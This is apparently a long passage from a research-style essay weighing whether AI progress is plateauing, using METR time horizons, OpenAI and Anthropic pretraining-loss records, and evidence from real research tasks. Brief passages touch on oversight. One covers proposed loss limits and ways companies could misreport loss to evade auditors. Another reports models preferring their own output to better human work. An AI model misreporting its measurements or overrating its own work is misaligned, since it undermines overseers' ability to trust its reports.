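The flat stretch still matters to the dispute because the best models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 170 days. Some of that growth was easy to achieve because longer tasks in the flat stretch were not much harder. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every 100 days, on tasks where each doubling is a larger step in difficulty. If those point estimates are roughly right, measuring progress by difficulty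 would make the recent speed-up look larger and a plateau less likely.

#### Errors in the human timings

METR also treats the length of each task as exact, although it is often estimated from a few people's attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, tests how much this matters by accounting for the small number of timings, the people who failed and the tasks that nobody completed.

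Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Allowing for uncertain timings widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is stable because multiplying every task length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number too, which leaves the slope of the logarithmic line unchanged. Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious. Suppose that

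true length = c × (recorded length)^k

The constant c does not affect the slope, but the true doubling time is the reported one divided by k. If k were 1.1, a reported doubling time of 110 days would correspond to a true doubling time of 100 days.

Kwa and colleagues suspect an error of this kind in their own results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024. Annotators seem to have underestimated how long the easiest fixes would take, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

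ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded lengths of harder tasks would then be too short relative to easier ones, so k would be greater than 1 and METR's figures would understate the pace of progress.

#### Tasks that are too short

As models improve, there are also fewer tasks that they fail. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When few failures remain, a percentage score flattens, but a time horizon becomes erratic because the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a few failures on the longest tasks. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable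 with its current suite.

Adding longer tasks helps only while they remain single tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months are partly like this, since a team can divide them into pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI systems could divide projects equally well, those that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take a person two months. But if it works for many projects, time horizons could rise sharply with little further gain in ability, and neither an exponential nor an S-curve would describe them.

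## Training-loss records and the claim that pretraining had stalled

METR has to keep adding longer tasks as models improve. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it needs no tasks. It measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. It therefore leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later and is used to make reasoning models.

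In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. Outsiders could not check these reports, because companies rarely publish their training losses. OpenAI released its training-loss record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

### What the loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with a short sentence. A researcher gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the next word, "chocolate". Repeating this for every token and averaging the negative logarithms gives the loss:

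L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position i. Perplexity is e^L, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92. Raising the probability to 47% lowers the loss to 0.76.

Training loss can keep falling after a test score has reached its maximum. If the probability a model gives the right token rises from 90% to 99%, its loss on that token falls, even though a test would count both answers as correct.

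Loss has a minimum above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows what that minimum is, and loss would flatten near it even if developers kept improving their methods.

Scaling laws also predict that the loss will fall more and more slowly. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same percentage of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. Suppose the floor is 0.50, a model has a loss of 0.90, and ten times the computing power removes 15% of the gap. Three successive tenfold increases would lower the loss to 0.84, then 0.79, then 0.75, in steps of 0.060, 0.051 and 0.043. If a company used ten times as much computing power every year, each year's gain would be 15% smaller than the last, even though its models were improving as the scaling law predicts.

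Models can keep becoming more able as the loss falls in these smaller steps, because the gains compound over long texts. A model with a loss of L per token gives a text of n tokens a probability of e^(−nL). For a program of 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.03 multiplies that probability by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. This exaggerates the practical benefit, since many programs can do the same job, but it shows why a change in the second decimal place can matter.

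### The reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that some OpenAI employees thought the company's next large model, Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

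OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the claim that pretraining had stalled returned that summer with GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites headlines that declared scaling dead and quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". Epoch AI expected that training compute could start growing again, because OpenAI would have more computing power relative to the size of its training runs.

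These reports left open whether the loss had stopped falling or was still falling without much visible benefit. OpenAI's record helps to answer that.

### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He considers progress in prediction key to understanding advances in AI. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

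Orion's loss was therefore only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This fits what the employees reportedly noticed, but it does not show that pretraining had stopped working, since scaling laws predict that the drops will shrink.

The stronger evidence for a stall comes from the models after GPT-4.5. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

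The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached losses below 0.8. The 2025 claim that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled was fairly accurate for its main models, but the later improvement shows that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit.

### Fitting a break to 13 models

Two days after OpenAI published its record, METR reported that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

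The analysis fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

L = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the date in years and k is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break, when the last term is zero, and b + c afterwards. The usual way to fit such a curve is to try many dates for k, find the a, b and c that minimise the sum of squared errors for each date, and keep the date with the smallest sum. METR's fit puts the break in February 2026, with a fall of 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after.

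This takes four adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 13 models. Suppose five models follow the break, spread evenly over nine months, and their losses scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the line after the break is fitted to those five alone, the standard error of its slope is

SE = 0.02 / √Σ(t − t̄)² ≈ 0.034 a year

Two standard errors either side of 0.156 give a range of about 0.09 to 0.22, or four to ten times the earlier rate. METR has since also put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, but its range comes from different ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

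The 13 models may also provide fewer than 13 independent data points. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or very similar ones.

A straight line also describes the years before 2026 poorly. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three years at 0.022 a year. It then barely moved for nearly three years, except in GPT-4.5. The rate of 0.022 a year is therefore an average of one steep drop and a long period with little change. If GPT-3.5 dates from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the loss fell faster between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in 2026.

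The change of pace at OpenAI looks real, though its size is uncertain. Searching for a break can turn one up by chance, as Epoch AI found for its own index when it simulated steady progress. Chance is unlikely here because OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then fell by about 0.1 within a year. The break also doesn't depend on an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss, which Cotra and colleagues left out.

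### Why the loss may have fallen so fast

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed work arrived at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it could catch up a lot by using more computing power. gw estimates that another five to six months passed before GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run, which outsiders expect to take three or four months.

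gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Two facts support it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which breaks the earlier pattern of growth. And GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall in 2026 only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached a year earlier.

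The recent pace also looks less extraordinary when averaged over the pause. overfeed.news mentions a model with a loss of about 0.76, which would mean that loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026, a quarter of the rate since the break.

If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances like the one AI has already brought to mathematics could come to pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If a company's loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, but at 0.022 a year it would need more than three years.

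Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. This would help separate the explanations for the fall in loss. If the old and new models lay on one smooth curve, extra compute would account for the fall. If the new models lay well below the curve of the old ones, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

#### Possible errors in the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

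One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses over 1,000 tokens of code add up to 900, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has an average loss of 1.00, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens.

OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If it doesn't, the longer tokens may have hidden some real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

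A change in the mix of training data could also explain part of the fall in loss, because a model that trains on more code will usually predict OpenAI's code better, even if it gets no better at predicting other text. Patel and Han avoided comparing models by their loss on a fixed dataset because their models had trained on different data. Raschka suggests that developers may still gain from adjusting how much code they include in training.

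### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own losses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the loss curve covers models from Claude 1 to the latest internal ones. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

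This weakens the claim that pretraining in general had stalled. If the whole industry had run out of ways to improve pretraining, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. The evidence also fits gw's view that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. But two companies are a small sample, and neither record can confirm or refute the 2024 reports about Google.

### Rising ability at the same loss

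Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss alone mainly because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage lists the losses and capability scores of several OpenAI models from his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
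|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from an index that oaoage calls AECI. They are close to those on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI puts o3 at about 147.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons, which come from different tests, also rose, from about nine minutes for GPT-4o to about 94 minutes for o3 on METR's older tasks.

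The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also uses far more computing power to answer a question. But it is strong evidence that ability can rise quickly while the loss stays flat. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's losses for 2024 and 2025 could easily have wrongly concluded that capabilities had plateaued.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

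GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason at length before answering. Better pretraining and reinforcement learning each seem to have improved ability, but only better pretraining lowered the loss.

### Why the indexes did not jump in 2026

The reverse puzzle arose in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but capability indexes stayed on their earlier trend. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by ten index points. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points, four times the recent trend of 14. One pair of models can't establish a reliable rate, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

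Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested a break in the training-loss trend in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They expected capability indexes to show a break too, because the loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows one at the corresponding time.

Their explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens before its answer, and it can get better at using them while its next-token prediction hardly improves. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so better prediction and better use of tokens both raise the scores. How much each contributed to the improvement in OpenAI's models has also varied over time.

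Until late 2025, better use of output tokens could have raised the scores while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, better prediction could have provided more of the gain. For overall improvement to stay on trend, however, gains from token use must have slowed at about the time the loss began falling faster. The note offers only a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

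A simpler possibility is that the indexes began rising faster, but by too little to detect. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November was at the top of the range projected from Epoch AI's earlier trend, though the model came from Anthropic, whose training loss showed a less obvious break.

Researchers could test METR's explanation by having old and new models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. If the explanation is right, these scores should follow the loss more closely and rise faster from early 2026, even though the usual scores do not.

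### Limits on the loss

Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a certain milestone. Such an agreement could make future loss records harder to interpret, because loss might level off when companies chose to hold it there rather than because better models had become harder to build.

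Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but warn that companies could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. If a company then abandoned the limit, its loss could drop suddenly, much as gw thinks OpenAI's did in 2026.

A limit would also give companies a reason to report a loss that understates their models' ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Kaplan also warns that companies could alter the reported loss by changing how they organise training or format the test data.

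A limit on loss also would not necessarily stop models from becoming more capable. Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human.

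## Evidence from real research work

Training losses, index scores and time horizons are mostly measured automatically. Much professional work can't be measured this way, because a person has to judge whether a research plan is worth the money or whether new code will be easy to maintain. If models were getting better only at tasks a computer can check, the usual measures could keep improving even though models were no better at other work.

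A gap between test scores and real work doesn't by itself show a plateau. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If maintainers always reject half of the passing fixes, and the share that passes rises from 40% to 80%, the share of usable fixes rises from 20% to 40%. The usable share is much lower than the benchmark score, but both double. In a plateau, the usable share would stay near 20% while the score climbed, and only repeated measurements of similar work could reveal that.

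### OpenAI's internal tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates for two lengths of task.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
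| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks come from OpenAI's everyday research, so they include the messy work that benchmark designers tend to leave out. An agent succeeds if it completes the task without human intervention, and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI sorts the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing most of its tasks.

The ratio of successes to failures started low, then nearly tripled in seven months in the shorter group and more than tripled in the longer group. Performance wasn't flat over this period, though two dates are too few to show whether the pace of improvement changed.

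The sample of jobs may have changed along with the agents. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder jobs, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also learn which jobs suit it, which would exaggerate the improvement. The mix of jobs matters because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. If a team split its work evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the work, the rate would rise to about 63%, even if the agents had not improved at either job.

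Heavier spending could also have helped. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, enough for many repeated attempts.

### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already published a sceptical essay on self-improving AI in September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Three days after OpenAI's release, he used the new data to attack the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success in real use inside OpenAI and Google with those projected by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style horizon.

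For matching models, the projection is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If the same internal figures underlie the ratio of 33, the projection for OpenAI's matching model was about 6.6 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer test, because they compare each company's agents with a matching model rather than a better one from elsewhere.

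Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He writes that the forecasters had no real-world data and that automatically graded benchmarks naturally favour clear-cut tasks, and he doesn't accuse them of bad faith.

He discusses three objections from critics: that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. His essay uses little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. Until it does, outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic is far ahead, though the other two objections are easier to test.

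#### How much the choice of index matters

The index covers more than software, and Lee rated GPT-6 Astra two points lower on software than overall. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five points, so using the software score would shorten the projected horizon by about a quarter and lower a ratio from 33 to 25.

A more serious problem is that the projection goes beyond what METR could measure reliably. Horizons at 50% success are typically four to six times as long as those at 80%, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 26 to 40 hours at 50%. METR had warned in May that its suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Naam's comparison therefore tests an extrapolation from METR's data more than it tests the data.

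The two scales may also count different people's hours. If a researcher who knows a program well needs 15 minutes to change it and a skilled newcomer needs an hour, the same job can count as a 15-minute task in one dataset and a one-hour task in another. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so their estimates could easily be shorter than the times measured for outsiders.

#### Why the 80% line hardly moved

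The trend depends heavily on the chosen success rate. A rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks shows why. If we treat every task in a group as having a mid-range length (2.8 or 5.7 hours) and assume, as METR does, that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of length, the two success rates for each month determine a line. We can then read the horizon at any chosen success rate from that line.

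| Horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The October figure at 80% is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. It is the less reliable of the two, because it extrapolates the line to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

At 50% success, the internal horizon doubled about every five months. That is faster than METR's long-run doubling time of six and a half months, but slower than the 3.6 months in its November update, which would have meant growth of 3.9× over the same period. The gap between the internal horizon and the most recent benchmark trend may therefore be growing at 50% success too, though much more slowly than at 80%.

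Impossible tasks could explain part of the difference. Researchers sometimes ask for a speed-up that isn't achievable, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. Such tasks lower the highest possible score, as faulty questions do on a benchmark. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, and the horizon at 80% success would stay near zero however much the agent improved. METR's tasks have this problem much less, because people have completed most of them.

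Even after correcting for impossible tasks, the horizon falls far short of the forecasts. If a tenth of the tasks in both groups were impossible, the October horizon at 80% success would rise from 16 to about 26 minutes, and if a fifth were impossible, it would rise to about 44 minutes. It would reach 6.6 hours only if more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks were impossible. Naam is probably right that the projections greatly overstate what agents can reliably do in real research. His evidence that agents are also improving slowly at real work is weaker, since it covers only a few months and uses the success rate most sensitive to impossible tasks.

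### Work without an answer key

OpenAI's figures still count each task as a success or a failure. Epoch AI tried a finer measure on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group graded models against a list of requirements, using the standards it expects of its human staff. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

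In February, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to hand his own job to AI, and it failed every task. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In another round on 17 November, Hong reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. A count of tasks done to that standard would therefore have stayed at zero from February to November. Such a count doesn't show partial improvement, just as ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for an unfinished level.

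The average score for individual requirements did rise for Anthropic's models, from 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 in November, a few weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. If the tasks and marking were comparable, Anthropic's model improved sharply and OpenAI's did not improve. The two newer models scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index did not reflect their 17-point difference on this work.

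Results with a high average score can still be unusable. A report may have clear prose, correct sources and tidy charts, but if it misses the main finding, somebody has to redo it. Hong found weaknesses of this kind in the models, which reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to correct these faults by checking their own work. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

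All this work comes from one small research organisation, whose staff decided what counted as good. Another employer might be easier to please or might assign duller work. The trial is still useful evidence because the judges wanted to use the results, which benchmark graders rarely do.

METR found even lower performance on some of its own research work. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. METR judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same update found time horizons still growing about tenfold a year, a sharp contrast between checkable and judgment-based work. But a score of zero doesn't establish a trend, because older models would presumably have scored zero too, and the task can't show whether newer ones had come closer.

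### Have discoveries sped up?

Researchers can count discoveries worldwide instead of grading individual tasks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries for *How much has discovery accelerated?* and looked for a change in pace around January. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

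The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI discovered at least 18 of those 39. Disclosures for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 pace, though only 1.3% of its entries showed any sign of AI involvement.

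The number of discoveries can grow faster than their value. Reports of severe flaws generally grew less than reports of minor ones. One database recorded a 45% rise in known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 but only a 10% rise in those that attackers had exploited, although exploitation can lag by months or years. People also searched harder, and Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws.

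Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their worth. Progress on lists of open problems is a better measure, though the numbers are small. Mathematicians resolved 13 problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, three more had at least partial solutions, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the expected number for that period was about 1.2, and three or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Cunningham and Rush call the evidence from such lists weak.

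Cunningham and Rush examined seven records of improvements to algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, five contributions came from AI, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The best proven limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices had barely improved since 1990.

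Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported beating the best known results on five optimisation problems with a simple model and little computing power. AI may be worse at this kind of work, or people may have spent less on it. Companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret, and at least one restricts how far its public models can help others build frontier AI.

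These records measure the combined output of people, computers and AI. A steady line means that AI has not yet visibly changed the total, but AI could still be improving. Stockfish's steady gains, for instance, are not evidence of whether the language models of 2026 are better than those of 2025, because only one change to the program is credited to a language model, and it added no rating points.

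### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Finding out whether discoveries are speeding up in private requires evidence from inside the companies. METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

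METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

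With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the apparent speed-up. The lowest of these estimates is still slightly above 1, so none of them suggests a slowdown.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the contributions add up, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating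 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from this than Naam does. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away.

The assessment can't support such a strong conclusion by itself, because its central number comes from benchmarks. METR had access to real research at Anthropic, but it could still measure performance best on tasks with clear answers. We can't tell from the assessment whether models were improving as fast at choosing research questions as they were on tests.

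Readers also can't check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can see roughly what is missing, but they can't redo the analysis or judge how well the missing evidence supports the 80% figure.

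This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic read some of the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

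### A lag behind the benchmarks

The measurements of real work fit a lag much better than a plateau. Naam's ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of 18 months at METR's recent pace. At the 50% success level, the projected horizon of 26 to 40 hours is 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data, which is a lag of about 13 to 15 months at the same pace. By these rough estimates, agents in October 2026 handled OpenAI's real research about as well as the benchmark trend would have suggested for the spring or late summer of 2025.

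The lag may be growing, and if it grows for long enough, it can look like a plateau. This could happen if developers kept improving models mainly on tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI's doubled success rate and the jump between two versions of Claude in Epoch AI's trial are evidence that it had not happened by the autumn of 2026, though each covers less than a year. The most useful next step would be to give successive models the same real tasks and mix their work with human work, so that the judges don't know which is which.

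Even steady improvement on such tasks might speed up research less than expected. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people the work in between that is hard to formalise. He points to software, where AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies but has sped up releases only moderately, with unclear benefits for users. If research follows the same pattern, the work left to people could cause its pace to level off even while AI systems keep getting better at the tasks they are given.
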